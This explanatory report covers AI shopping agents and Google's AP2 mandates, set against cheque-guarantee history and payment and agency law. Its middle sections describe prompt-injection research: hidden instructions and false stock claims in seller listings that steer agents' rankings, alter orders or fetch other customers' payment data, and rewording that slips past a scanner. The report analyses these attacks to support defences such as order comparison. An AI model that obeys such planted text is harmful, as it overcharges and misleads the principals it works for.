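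A mandate doesn't prevent every honest mistake either. One of the three approved printers might not work with the principal's computer, and an order for it would still pass every test. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats, including a related one in which the agent fills in missing constraints itself instead of asking the user. The principal then approves limits that look complete but partly reflect the agent's guesses.

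### How a seller's text can change the agent's choice

An agent comparing printers has to read descriptions written by their sellers. Chrome for Developers (2026) explains that a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection because it processes instructions and data as a single sequence of text. It concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, a small test of AP2 from January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta built a shopping agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. In ten ordinary trials, it never put an irrelevant product first. When one product's description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

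In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data through the chat and succeeded twice. These percentages are very rough because there was only one shopping task and ten trials per condition. The shoe test also measured rankings, not purchases, and a user who saw the results might have rejected the top one.

Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests in September 2026, using the unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2. The user and the agent's operator were honest, and the attacker was a seller who could write anything in its product listings. The main tests used the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models, one of which is the default in AP2's samples.

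| What the seller's text changed | Model | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| The items, prices or payee in the order | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Which of the displayed products the agent recommended | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The 90% and 56% success rates come from the last of three rounds, after the researchers had improved the wording. In the first round, the same attacks succeeded in 32% and 14% of trials. The final rates therefore better reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve than what a careless one would. But an attacker could easily afford to persist, since running the study's 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost $7.35.

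The attack on the agent's recommendation is the hardest to prevent because it contains no instruction for a filter that looks for suspicious commands to detect. The seller falsely states that a cheaper product is no longer available and that a more expensive one has replaced it. An honest seller might write the same thing truthfully. The agent then recommends the more expensive product, and the resulting order correctly lists a real product at its advertised price.

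This attack worked on all seventeen Google models tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The older Flash-Lite model had the lowest rate and its successor the highest, so upgrading to a newer model can increase vulnerability. More expensive models weren't reliably more resistant, and the attack succeeded in 67.1% of trials on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 41.1%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 recommended the unfamiliar expensive brand in only 1.2% of cases. Otherwise it declined to do so, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. A model can evidently learn to treat a seller's claim as unverified. But a merchant or bank that receives an order can't rely on this, because it doesn't choose the principal's model.

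Google's consumer assistant responded differently to the seller's claim depending on where the claim appeared. It rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it read the same claim on a web page. It never recommended that product when the page was otherwise identical but lacked the claim. The samples are small, but a shopping agent normally gets its product information from web pages and merchants' systems, not from text the user pastes in.

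### What constraints can limit

AP2's designers expected agents to make bad choices under attack. Its security guidance says that checking the constraints still ensures that the worst financial and logical effects are "strictly bounded". For the printer, those bounds allow one purchase of an approved model, from an approved shop, for at most £200.

Louck and colleagues tested part of this defence. They took orders that sellers had successfully manipulated, using 27 models from several companies, and applied the two constraints set by AP2's sample agent for absent principals.

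- The list of allowed payees rejected all 634 orders that sent the money to someone else.
- A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price. In these, a product listed at $349 cost $401.35 at checkout.
- Neither constraint rejected any of the 597 orders with an unwanted extra, because the total hadn't changed.
- A tight maximum rejected all 567 orders for a dearer product, but a generous one would have let them through.

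A line-items constraint, which the sample doesn't set, would catch an extra listed separately in the order, but not an accessory the seller had bundled into the product itself.

Constraints can therefore prevent many unwanted purchases, but they don't control how the agent chooses among the purchases they allow. Suppose the cheapest approved printer costs £140 and a seller's false claim leads the agent to buy one for £195. The principal loses £55, even though every verifier correctly approves the order. AP2 is right that the loss can't exceed £200 if someone enforces single use. But an office agent with a larger budget could overpay by £5 on each of 1,000 orders, costing its principal £5,000 without breaking any limit.

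A more serious objection is that an attacker may influence the limits before anyone signs them. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent provider uses a second AI agent to compare the proposed mandate with the user's request, but an update to its instructions has made it accept differences too readily.

A merchant then says that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and that it will name the payee at checkout. Its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into the open mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. The second agent doesn't object. The trusted surface shows the camera with an expected cost of $50 and presents the higher limit as headroom. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

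In this case the constraint works as AP2 intends, but it enforces the merchant's limit instead of the user's. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state clearly when there is no payee restriction, and refuse a maximum above the user's original limit. To refuse such a maximum, the surface needs a record of the original limit that the shopping agent can't rewrite.

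Constraints do not prevent the lookup of another customer's payment details. The agent looks up payment methods before there is an order, so a verifier has no closed mandate to test. A bank could apply every constraint correctly and still release the wrong person's details.

### Tying the order to what the agent saw

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds checks before and during the AP2 purchase. It compares the agent's actions with facts that software can record, and mostly avoids judging whether a seller's text is honest.

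A-VIP protects payment details by preventing the agent from specifying whose details it wants. The agent supplies only the current session number, and the credential provider identifies the user from the login. The provider then returns a token that only one merchant can use, once, for one order. A seller can still tell the agent to look up somebody else, but the agent has no way to make that request. An ordinary access check at the provider would also block the lookup, but wouldn't by itself tie the token to the order. Google has accepted the underlying problem as a bug of moderate severity.

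To protect the order, A-VIP records each product and price as the agent sees them. It then rejects an order if any of the following is true:

- it contains a product that the listing didn't show;
- a price differs from the listing;
- the quantity is more than the principal requested;
- the total doesn't equal the sum of the items;
- the payment goes to someone other than the merchant that displayed the product.

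Tax and delivery can still appear as separate items if the listing showed them or the principal authorised them. If a £179 printer became £189 at checkout with no explanation, the software would reject the order.

In the tests, these comparisons blocked every type of altered order and rejected no legitimate orders. One assumption behind this result is that an honest shopping agent records the listing. AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so a provider that adopts A-VIP should keep the record in ordinary software that the language model can't change.

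The researchers also tried scanning sellers' text for signs of manipulation, but with much less success. When other AI models were shown the scanner's verdicts and rewrote the text in response, 79% of the attempts to alter an order eventually got past it. The scanner also flagged 12% of harmless text in a deliberately varied test. This is why A-VIP relies mainly on comparing orders.

None of the comparisons can detect a false claim that a cheaper product is unavailable. When Louck and colleagues applied them to 68 orders in which such a claim had succeeded, all 68 passed, because the products were real, the prices matched and the right merchant received the money. A-VIP's only option for these orders is to refer them to the principal.

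### When to ask the principal again

A-VIP prompts for confirmation when the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request, unless the principal has set a budget. This rule would have triggered a prompt for all 68 manipulated orders. A seller could avoid the prompt by promoting a bad product at the lowest price.

The rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. Louck and colleagues tested it on 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It triggered a confirmation prompt for all 16 requests without a budget and for none of the 8 with one. They conclude that setting a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without weakening the protection.

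That conclusion seems too optimistic. If a £200 budget counts as approval for any price up to £200, a seller can still move the agent from the £140 printer to the £195 one without a confirmation prompt. Elsewhere the paper says purchases under a generous budget do go to the principal for confirmation. That would catch the switch to the £195 printer, but it would also bring back many of the unnecessary prompts.

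A simpler policy is for the agent to ask before every purchase. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before buying anything or sending an email. This suits someone who buys a few things a month and is at the screen anyway. It works less well for an office that uses an agent so that staff don't have to approve each order. People may also stop reading the prompts.

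Louck and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation fails if users approve automatically, but they didn't test how often this happens. Research on other kinds of prompt gives some idea. In 2012, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested when they installed it. Of those surveyed online, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

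However, people don't ignore every warning. A 2013 analysis of more than 25 million browser warnings found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. None of these warnings concerned a purchase, so the percentages may not apply to shopping, but they suggest that design and the seriousness of the risk affect whether people heed a prompt.

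How often a prompt is justified probably matters too. Suppose an agent makes ten purchases a week and one in 500 is wrong. If it asks for approval every time, the principal sees about one bad purchase a year among 499 good ones. Cashiers had much the same difficulty, since nearly all the signatures they saw were genuine. If the agent asked about only one purchase in 20, and the bad one was still among them, the principal would get about 25 prompts a year.

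A useful prompt should also give the principal a reason to disagree. For a £179 printer, it would show that a £140 model also meets the request, and that the only evidence the cheaper one is unavailable comes from the seller. Without those facts, "Approve £179 for a printer?" looks routine. The trusted surface should build the prompt from recorded prices and constraints. If the agent wrote the prompt, it could repeat the seller's false claim as its own explanation, much as the merchant's talk of headroom helped persuade the camera buyer.

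Some questions are better asked at the start, while the principal is still thinking about the task. Fortune's article proposes that the agent provider keep the original request, convert it into limits that other systems can enforce, and have the principal approve those limits before the agent begins. For the shirt, the limits would include a ban on purchases. For the printer, this would be the time to ask whether "by Friday" means payment or delivery, and whether the principal wants the cheapest of the three models or would pay more for a better one.

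An absent principal may not answer a prompt in time, so they should decide in advance what happens if they don't reply. One option is to buy nothing. Another is for ordinary software to try to order the approved printers from the five shops, starting with the lowest price. If the £140 model really has sold out everywhere, every order for it will fail and the software can try the next cheapest. If a seller lied about the stock, another shop may well accept the order.

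## Keeping evidence and deciding who bears the loss

Even with careful checks, principals will later dispute some purchases, and somebody has to bear the loss. The cashier's checks on a guaranteed cheque helped to settle in advance who that would be. Comparing the signatures might catch a thief, but even if the cashier missed one, following the procedure earned the shop the bank's guarantee. Levi and colleagues reported that in 1991 a retailer lost nothing on a stolen cheque as long as it could convince the card issuer that it had followed the procedure.

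The shop's main evidence was the cheque. The card number on the back suggested that the cashier had seen a card, but nothing showed whether he had compared the signatures or whether the customer had signed in front of him. Several banks had become less willing to reimburse shops when the signature on the cheque did not closely match the one on the card.

Shops didn't always have the evidence they needed. When a thief used a £100 or £250 guarantee card, some banks didn't tell the shop that the guarantee was for more than £50, hoping it would claim only £50. On credit card payments, the customer took the top copy of the voucher, so a thief left with the clearest signature and the best fingerprints. Levi and colleagues recommended that the shop or the bank keep that copy instead. One chain asked customers whose cheques exceeded the guarantee to write their name and address on the back, which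 gave handwriting examiners more writing to examine.

### When the signature was forged

Section 24 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 makes a forged signature on a cheque "wholly inoperative", except against someone the law bars from raising the forgery. Ellinger and Lee classify a cheque with a forged customer's signature as one the bank never had a mandate to pay. A bank that takes the money from the customer's account must therefore normally refund it.

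This protects even a careless customer. *The Customer's Duty of Care to His Banker* (1986) discusses a company whose lax accounting allowed an employee to steal from it for years with forged cheques. The company's banks still bore the loss.

Under section 24, a shop holding a forged cheque can't claim against the account holder, so it depends on the bank's guarantee. First Sport v Barclays, a test case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1993, concerned whether the guarantee covered forgeries.

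Someone used a stolen card and a forged cheque to buy goods for £49.99 from First Sport, a company in Tyne and Wear. Barclays refused to pay, and a county court agreed with the bank in July 1992. On 9 March 1993 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision by two to one. According to The Independent's *Bank 'liable over forged cheque'* (1993), Sir Thomas Bingham and Lord Justice Evans held that Barclays still had to keep its promise to pay, since the signatures on the cheque and the card seemed to match. LCCSA's *First Sport Ltd v Barclays Bank plc (1993)* (1993), a short notice from an association of London solicitors, names the third judge as Lord Justice Kennedy, so he must have been the dissenter.

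The result is compatible with section 24 if the guarantee is a separate promise from the bank to the shop. The House of Lords had described the guarantee in much this way in 1977 in *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis v Charles*, a criminal case about the dishonest use of a cheque card. A customer who uses the card represents to the shop that he has the bank's actual authority to make the contract set out on the card, under which the bank will honour the cheque. On this view, a forged cheque can be unenforceable against the account holder while the bank still owes the shop £49.99.

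A thief has no authority from the bank to make such a contract. Barclays argued that it owed nothing when a fraudster presented the card, but the majority rejected this. There are practical arguments for putting the loss on either the shop or the bank. Only the shop could see the person signing. But the shop could not know that a card with a matching signature was stolen, while the bank chose how to design the card, whom to send it to and how quickly to circulate reports of theft.

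The Independent reported that the ruling could cost Barclays "tens of millions of pounds" and that the bank would appeal to the House of Lords. Much of this would have been a kind of loss that banks were used to bearing. In 1990, when they generally reimbursed shops that had followed the procedure, banks lost £25.3 million on fraudulent cheques passed at retailers. If Barclays had won, it could have passed its share of such losses to the shops.

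By 2009 the scheme's conditions made the guarantee void unless the account holder had signed the cheque, which was the rule Barclays had wanted from the court. Even a perfect forgery failed that condition, so a shop could do everything right and still lose the money. Under the same rules, banks had to make the conditions available at their branches and not print them on the card, so few shop cashiers are likely to have read them.

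First Sport may not have been the reason the banks changed the wording. The Independent called the card in the case an "old-style" Connect card (Connect was Barclays' debit card), which suggests that newer cards already carried different terms before the Court of Appeal ruled. The Payments Council set out the 2009 conditions without mentioning the case. The ruling may have encouraged other banks to adopt similar wording, but these sources don't establish that it did.

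### How third-party losses were shared

Card issuers bore about £2 million of the £6 million of third-party fraud that the Payments Council identified in 2008. The rest, about £4 million, was cheques that banks returned unpaid to the businesses that had accepted them. The guarantee was meant to protect these businesses, but they bore about two thirds of the loss.

That is only about 4p for each of the 95 million guaranteed cheques written that year, but it fell unevenly. Just over a quarter of the businesses surveyed had had a "guaranteed" cheque returned unpaid, for reasons such as exceeding the limit. The second most mentioned drawback, after the time cheques took to clear, was that the guarantee wasn't absolute. The figures don't show how many cheques were returned because a thief had signed them and how many because of an error such as a missing card number.

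The contrast with First Sport matters for anyone designing a guarantee for agents. If a merchant keeps its money whenever it has made the required checks, it has a good reason to make them. If it loses the money anyway when the buyer turns out to be a thief, checking still prevents some losses, but the merchant bears the losses from thieves it could not have detected.

### What a careful check was worth to the shop

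Banks also tried to reward careful checking directly. A shop that kept a card being used fraudulently could claim £50, and the banks paid about 6,000 of these rewards a year. But the shop decided who received the money. Some shops gave it to the cashier, some gave it to the supervisor, some kept it, and others never claimed it.

The careful cashier in the earlier example caught 4 thieves in 10,000 cheque payments and wrongly challenged about 500 honest customers. He would have earned £200 in rewards. If he spent an extra ten seconds on each signature and five minutes on each challenge, the work would have taken about 70 hours, earning him just under £3 an hour. A fraud investigator quoted by Levi and colleagues put shop staff's pay at £5,000 a year, or about £2.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. The rewards would just about have covered his wages for the extra time, but the checks would also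 have irritated 500 honest customers and everyone queuing behind them. The banks estimated that they saved £500 for each stolen card stopped, so he would have saved them £2,000, ten times the rewards.

Store managers wanted short queues, and the bank bore the loss on a properly guaranteed cheque. Some chains countered these incentives by criticising managers whose stores recovered few cards relative to the number of fraudulent cheques they accepted, particularly when a cheque exceeded the guarantee limit and the bank charged part of the loss back to the store. Levi and colleagues suggested counting losses from poor signatures against managers' performance targets, which might encourage them to train staff properly.

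Charging losses back could also discourage shops from investigating fraud. At some large shops, an employee would help a fraudster obtain instant credit by falsely ticking a box to say the fraudster had shown extra identification, and the two would share the proceeds. If the shop investigated and found this out, some finance companies charged it for the loss, so it was better off not investigating. Other companies bore the loss themselves and thanked the shop for investigating.

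Some merchants took part in the fraud by agreeing to accept stolen cheques, normally up to the guarantee limit. The thief signed the cheques, the merchant wrote the card number on the back, and they split the money. No goods changed hands, and investigators often found that there was no genuine business. The cheques met every visible condition of the guarantee because the merchant, who was responsible for checking them, was helping to commit the fraud.

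Banks found it hard to stop such merchants because a business needed no agreement with them to accept guaranteed cheques. With credit cards, the bank that processed a merchant's payments could end the contract or require authorisation for every sale, but the merchant could often sign up with another bank that didn't know its history. Merchants that take card payments from agents still need a payment company's approval, so the company can exclude one it catches colluding. However, a colluding merchant's records may look better than an honest one's.

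### What the AP2 records can prove

A cheque recorded the result of the cashier's work but hardly any of the steps. AP2 keeps a fuller record, with a signed receipt for each mandate.

| Record | What it can show | Who may be able to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The order, and the approval of it | Agent or merchant |
| Checkout receipt | Whether the merchant accepted that mandate | Agent or merchant |
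| Payment mandate | The amount and payee, and the approval of them | Agent, credential provider, card network or payment processor |
| Payment receipt | Whether that payment mandate was accepted | Agent, credential provider, card network or payment processor |

If the principal disputes the purchase of the £179 printer, an investigator first repeats the merchant's original checks on the checkout mandate. They then recalculate the order's hash and compare it with the one in that mandate. They check that the payment mandate contains the same hash, which ties the payment to this order. Finally, they check that each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. If the merchant had replaced the order with one for a cheaper model to hide an overcharge, the hashes would not match.

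The specification calls the result a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", meaning that nobody who signed can plausibly deny it later. This overstates how well the record shows what people did, because a thief with the agent's key would leave a record just as complete and consistent.

The records also don't show that the printer arrived. The merchant issues its receipt when it accepts the mandate, so a colluding merchant could sign an order and a receipt for a printer that doesn't exist. A courier's record would be more useful in that dispute. The principal's original request is missing too, because AP2 leaves the agent to turn the request into a mandate. In the earlier case of the $50 camera, the records would show an approved limit of $80 but not how that limit was set.

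The bank handling a dispute may also have trouble assembling the records. It can get the payment records from the credential provider, but it has to ask the merchant or the agent for the records of the goods, and either of them may be at fault. Version 0.2 of AP2 has no automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate, though its designers say one would be very useful. The merchant's copy of the open mandate may also leave out the other four approved shops.

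The specification also does not cover how long anyone must keep these records or how disputes are decided. A credential provider would be wise to keep the receipts, the open mandates, its own count of their use and the cancellation status it relied on. Otherwise it could prove that a signature was valid, but not that it had refused a second printer purchase or checked for a cancellation.

### Verifiable Intent

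Mastercard and Google developed another framework, Verifiable Intent, for proving what a user authorised. Mastercard has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, which now also has AP2. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by their phone or computer, and records the limits they set and what they delegated. It can show a merchant and a card issuer different parts of the same record.

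Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it, though the two overlap because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. The practical difference is that Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2, so a bank could in principle check the same kind of evidence whichever shopping protocol the agent had used, without trusting the agent company's private logs.

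Kaushik wants this evidence to show what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. These are the right facts to establish, but people who agree on them can still disagree about who should pay for a printer nobody wanted, because that depends on contracts and the law.

### The rules a dispute falls under

A cardholder who disputes a purchase usually starts with the bank that issued the card. The bank can try to recover the money from the merchant's side through a chargeback. The card network's rules for chargebacks distinguish payments the cardholder never authorised from complaints about the goods, such as non-delivery. When a thief uses a card online, the merchant generally bears the loss. If the cardholder's bank authenticated the buyer through a system such as 3-D Secure, which might ask for approval in a banking app, the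 bank generally bears the loss instead.

This is close to the arrangement in First Sport, where a merchant that made the required check was paid even though the buyer was a thief. Each card network must decide whether a valid AP2 mandate gives the same protection, because AP2 can't change who is liable under the network's rules.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 govern the relationship between the customer and the bank. A payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it, or to a series that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies this, the bank has to prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded. The bank's record that someone used the card or other payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove consent, so the bank can't rely on a valid signature alone. Customers can have up to 13 months to report an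 unauthorised payment, which is a good reason to keep AP2 records for at least that long.

The EU directive on which the UK regulations are based has a similar structure. EU technical standards from 2018 also require a customer's authentication of most online payments to be tied to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate that covers five shops seems unlikely to meet this requirement when the principal signs it. The closed mandate names one amount and one payee, but the agent signs it rather than the principal.

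Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, is harsher on people who delegate. A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card normally loses at most $50. But under the official commentary, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. If a woman lent her brother a debit card to buy a $50 drill and he bought a $500 one, she would have to pay the full $500.

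An AI agent isn't a person under this rule, although the company that provides it is. Regulation E doesn't specify whether connecting a card to an agent counts as giving the card to that company. If it does count, telling the agent to stay within a budget would not protect the consumer against the bank, and neither would cancelling the task unless the bank was also told.

### Three disputes about the printer

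Suppose the principal is a UK consumer who pays with a card from a UK bank, so that the 2017 regulations apply.

If a thief steals the agent's key and the open mandates, then buys the £179 printer for delivery to another address, the payment passes every test. But the principal consented only to a purchase by the agent. The bank must normally refund the £179 by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may bear up to £35 of the loss from some unauthorised payments, but an honest customer bears nothing for most distance purchases, including ordinary online orders.

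The regulations give much less guidance on who finally bears the loss. If the agent's provider stored the key carelessly, the bank might want the provider to cover it. The regulations let the bank claim from another payment company or an intermediary in the payment if that party was responsible, but a company that only supplies a shopping agent may be neither. Who pays would then depend on contracts and on whether the card network let the bank charge the merchant.

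The case of the five shops is harder. The principal authorised one printer for up to £200, but the credential provider failed to keep count and the agent bought five for £200 each. If the bank's terms make the mandate the agreed form of consent, four of the payments lacked consent and the bank owes the principal £800. If the terms treat any payment made with a valid token as authorised, the bank can argue it owes nothing. The regulations allow a customer and a bank to agree spending limits on a payment instrument. They don't specify whether a constraint in an AP2 mandate is such a limit, or which of five simultaneous purchases was the authorised one, which matters if one shop refuses returns.

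The bank's position would be weaker if it had noticed the five orders. *Tacking fraud* (2026), an article on English banking law, explains that a bank has no general duty to investigate its customers' payments, but must inquire when it knows of particular circumstances that call for it. The courts now tie this duty to the limits of an agent's apparent authority. Five orders in the same second under a mandate for one printer would be a fairly clear warning. But the English cases concerned human agents, and a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to software.

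The principal has the weakest claim on the bank when the agent was misled. Suppose a seller falsely says that the £140 printer is unavailable and the agent buys the £195 one. The purchase is within the mandate, so the bank will probably treat it as authorised. The position in English law is similar when customers are tricked themselves. In 2018 criminals persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to have Barclays send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt held that a bank's ordinary duty is to carry out a customer's clear instructions, even when someone has deceived the customer into giving them.

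Since then, the UK has required banks to reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, but only for certain bank transfers, not card payments. The 2017 regulations do allow refunds of some card payments for which the customer hadn't agreed an exact amount, if the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A principal who had set a limit of £200 would struggle to argue that a charge of £195 was unexpectedly high.

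The principal may be better protected under consumer law. If they paid by credit card, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 can make the card issuer jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation about an item costing more than £100. A claim normally requires that the false statement influenced the buyer. Here only the software read it, and nothing in the Act settles whether influencing the software is enough.

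The simplest remedy is to cancel the purchase, which doesn't depend on who was misled. A UK consumer who buys most goods online can cancel within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. The principal could send the £195 printer back, probably paying the postage, and order the £140 one. A company doesn't have this right, and unless it is very small, its bank can also contract out of several of the payment rules that protect consumers.

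## Checking an agent's authority to sign a contract

If a firm disowns a one-year supply contract that its agent signed, the supplier may already have bought stock or turned other customers away. Both sides need to know when the agent signs whether it has authority to commit the firm.

The cheque guarantee scheme is least useful as a precedent for checking an agent's authority to sign a contract. As the Payments Council noted, banks did not issue cheque guarantee cards on limited companies' accounts, so cashiers never had to work out whether an employee could commit an employer. The bank also guaranteed payment only up to a limit, whereas a contract may have no upper limit and may impose duties for years. If the firm later denies that it authorised the agent, no bank pays the supplier.

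### How people sign for somebody else

The brother who took his sister's chequebook to the shop could have signed openly on her behalf by writing his own name with "p.p." and hers, which lawyers call a signature by procuration. This would not have met the conditions of the guarantee, but it could have made his sister liable on the cheque. Under section 25 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, such a signature is notice that the signer has "but a limited authority", and it binds the principal only if the signer stayed within the actual limits. If she had told him to spend no more than £50 and he wrote a cheque for £80, the shop could not have enforced it against her. The limit would not have appeared on the cheque, so the shop would have had to ask her about it to be safe.

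This rule applies to cheques and similar documents, not to ordinary contracts. But a mandate gives the recipient much the same warning, and it also states the limits. A supplier that has read a mandate for £10,000 could hardly claim it believed the agent could spend £24,000.

Banks use a stronger check for company accounts. The directors normally pass a resolution naming the people who may sign, and give the bank specimens of their signatures. The rules might allow any one of three people to sign for up to £5,000 and require two of them above that. The bank checks that enough people have signed and compares each signature with a specimen it already holds, so a thief can't supply the specimen. In a case reported in 1928, Barclays had paid cheques signed by one director of a Liverpool company, Liggett, when the rules required two signatures. The court held that the bank had breached its instructions,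 although it could still charge the company for cheques that had paid the company's debts. A supplier rarely has a copy of a company's list of authorised signatories.

A power of attorney is a deed in which one person, the donor, gives another the power to act for them. The person signing presents the original or a certified copy, and the recipient checks that the power covers the act in question. The deed can't show whether the donor has since revoked it. Under the Powers of Attorney Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales, if the recipient did not know of the revocation, the transaction is as valid as if the power still existed. For lasting powers of attorney, which people make in case they lose mental capacity, a bank can also use an access code to look up an official online record.

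### Actual and apparent authority

Actual authority is the authority a principal has given an agent, expressly or by implication. It covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", according to the leading US summary of agency law, quoted in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026). An employee told to keep a warehouse running can therefore order cartons, even if the instructions didn't mention them.

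Apparent authority can bind a principal to an act it never authorised, if the principal's own words or conduct led the other party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. In Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties, an English case from 1964, a director acted as managing director of a property company, although the board had never appointed him to that post. The other directors knew this and let him continue, so the company had to pay a firm of architects he had hired.

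A human agent can't normally create authority to sign a contract by claiming to have it. In The Ocean Frost, decided by the House of Lords in 1986, a shipping company's manager had taken a bribe and falsely said that his employer had approved a three-year charter. The employer was not liable, because the other side knew that such a deal was beyond the manager's usual powers and relied on his word. If an AI agent tells a supplier "I am authorised to agree to this", that statement is no better evidence of authority than the manager's was.

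Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. In Summers v Solomon (1857), a jeweller employed his nephew to run a shop and regularly paid for the stock he ordered. The nephew left, ordered more jewellery in his uncle's name and disappeared with it. The uncle had to pay because he had never told the supplier that his nephew had gone. A firm that withdraws an agent's authority should therefore tell its regular suppliers as well as cancel the agent's key. It is less clear how a court would treat a supplier that could have checked a live record of cancellations but didn't.

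If the principal isn't liable, the supplier can often sue a human agent for wrongly claiming to have authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the supplier loses this remedy unless it has a claim against the company that provides the AI. The principal may also choose to adopt the contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

### When the signer is software

An AI agent is not a person in law, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense. Deborah DeMott, who drafted a US summary of agency law, makes this argument in an article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. Agency is a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and owes them duties. DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool that its developer creates and its user deploys. On that view, a firm whose AI agent accepts a contract has itself accepted the contract, much as if it had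 faxed the acceptance. The law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance*, similarly concludes that people in the UK who deploy an AI system to accept terms are bound by what it accepts.

DeMott thinks apparent authority could still be useful where a business presents software to outsiders as able to act for it. Mik objects that if the software is a tool, its user is responsible anyway, so the doctrine adds nothing. Mik also argues that the doctrine requires the outsider to see two parties, a principal and a representative, whereas a customer on a shop's website probably sees only the shop. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. When two AI agents deal with each other, there may be no human on either side to form a belief about the other agent's authority.

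These objections are convincing for a company's own website but less so for a purchasing agent that carries a mandate. The mandate identifies the firm and the agent separately and states what the agent may do. If the firm were responsible for everything its tool did, a supplier could read a £10,000 limit, ignore it and hold the firm to a £24,000 contract. The supplier would then be better off than if it had dealt with an employee. A court could avoid this by treating the limit as something the firm itself had told the supplier.

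The other party's belief that the agent has authority also has to be reasonable. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a social media post about a customer who spent an hour persuading a small UK business's chatbot to offer larger and larger discounts. The chatbot eventually produced a code for 80% off, the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. Someone who has to persuade a chatbot for an hour to get 80% off has good reason to doubt that the owner approved the discount.

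Recent decisions and official statements point towards treating agents as tools, but none settles who is bound by a contract. In March 2026 a US court barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon's website. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban and described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*). The case concerned anti-hacking law, and the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, partly because the assistant ran in the user's browser. As Wu points out, the court did not decide what happens when an agent runs on its provider's servers, as more and more do.

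PYMNTS (2026) reports that since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI itself caused the harm. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

### Laws on automated contracts

US law accepted contracts between machines long before language models. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, completed in 1999, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

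Under the Act, the intention needed to form a contract comes from how people program and use the machine. A firm therefore can't escape a contract just because nobody there read it. But the supplier still has to show that the order came from the firm, and evidence of a good security procedure helps if the firm blames a hacker. The Act also lets parties agree on a procedure for catching errors. If a firm's order for 100 cartons is changed to 1,000 in transmission, and only the supplier skipped an agreed check that would have caught the change, the firm can avoid the effect of the error.

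The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a newer model, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and published it with a guide to enactment (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and a Commonwealth model law on digital trade aims to make UNCITRAL's newer texts easier to adopt, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

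Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to whoever used the system for that purpose. The parties can't deny attribution just because the result was unexpected. But the article leaves agency law in place and doesn't cover verifying who sent a message, so it wouldn't settle whether a thief had used the firm's key.

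Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a way out of some mistakes. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

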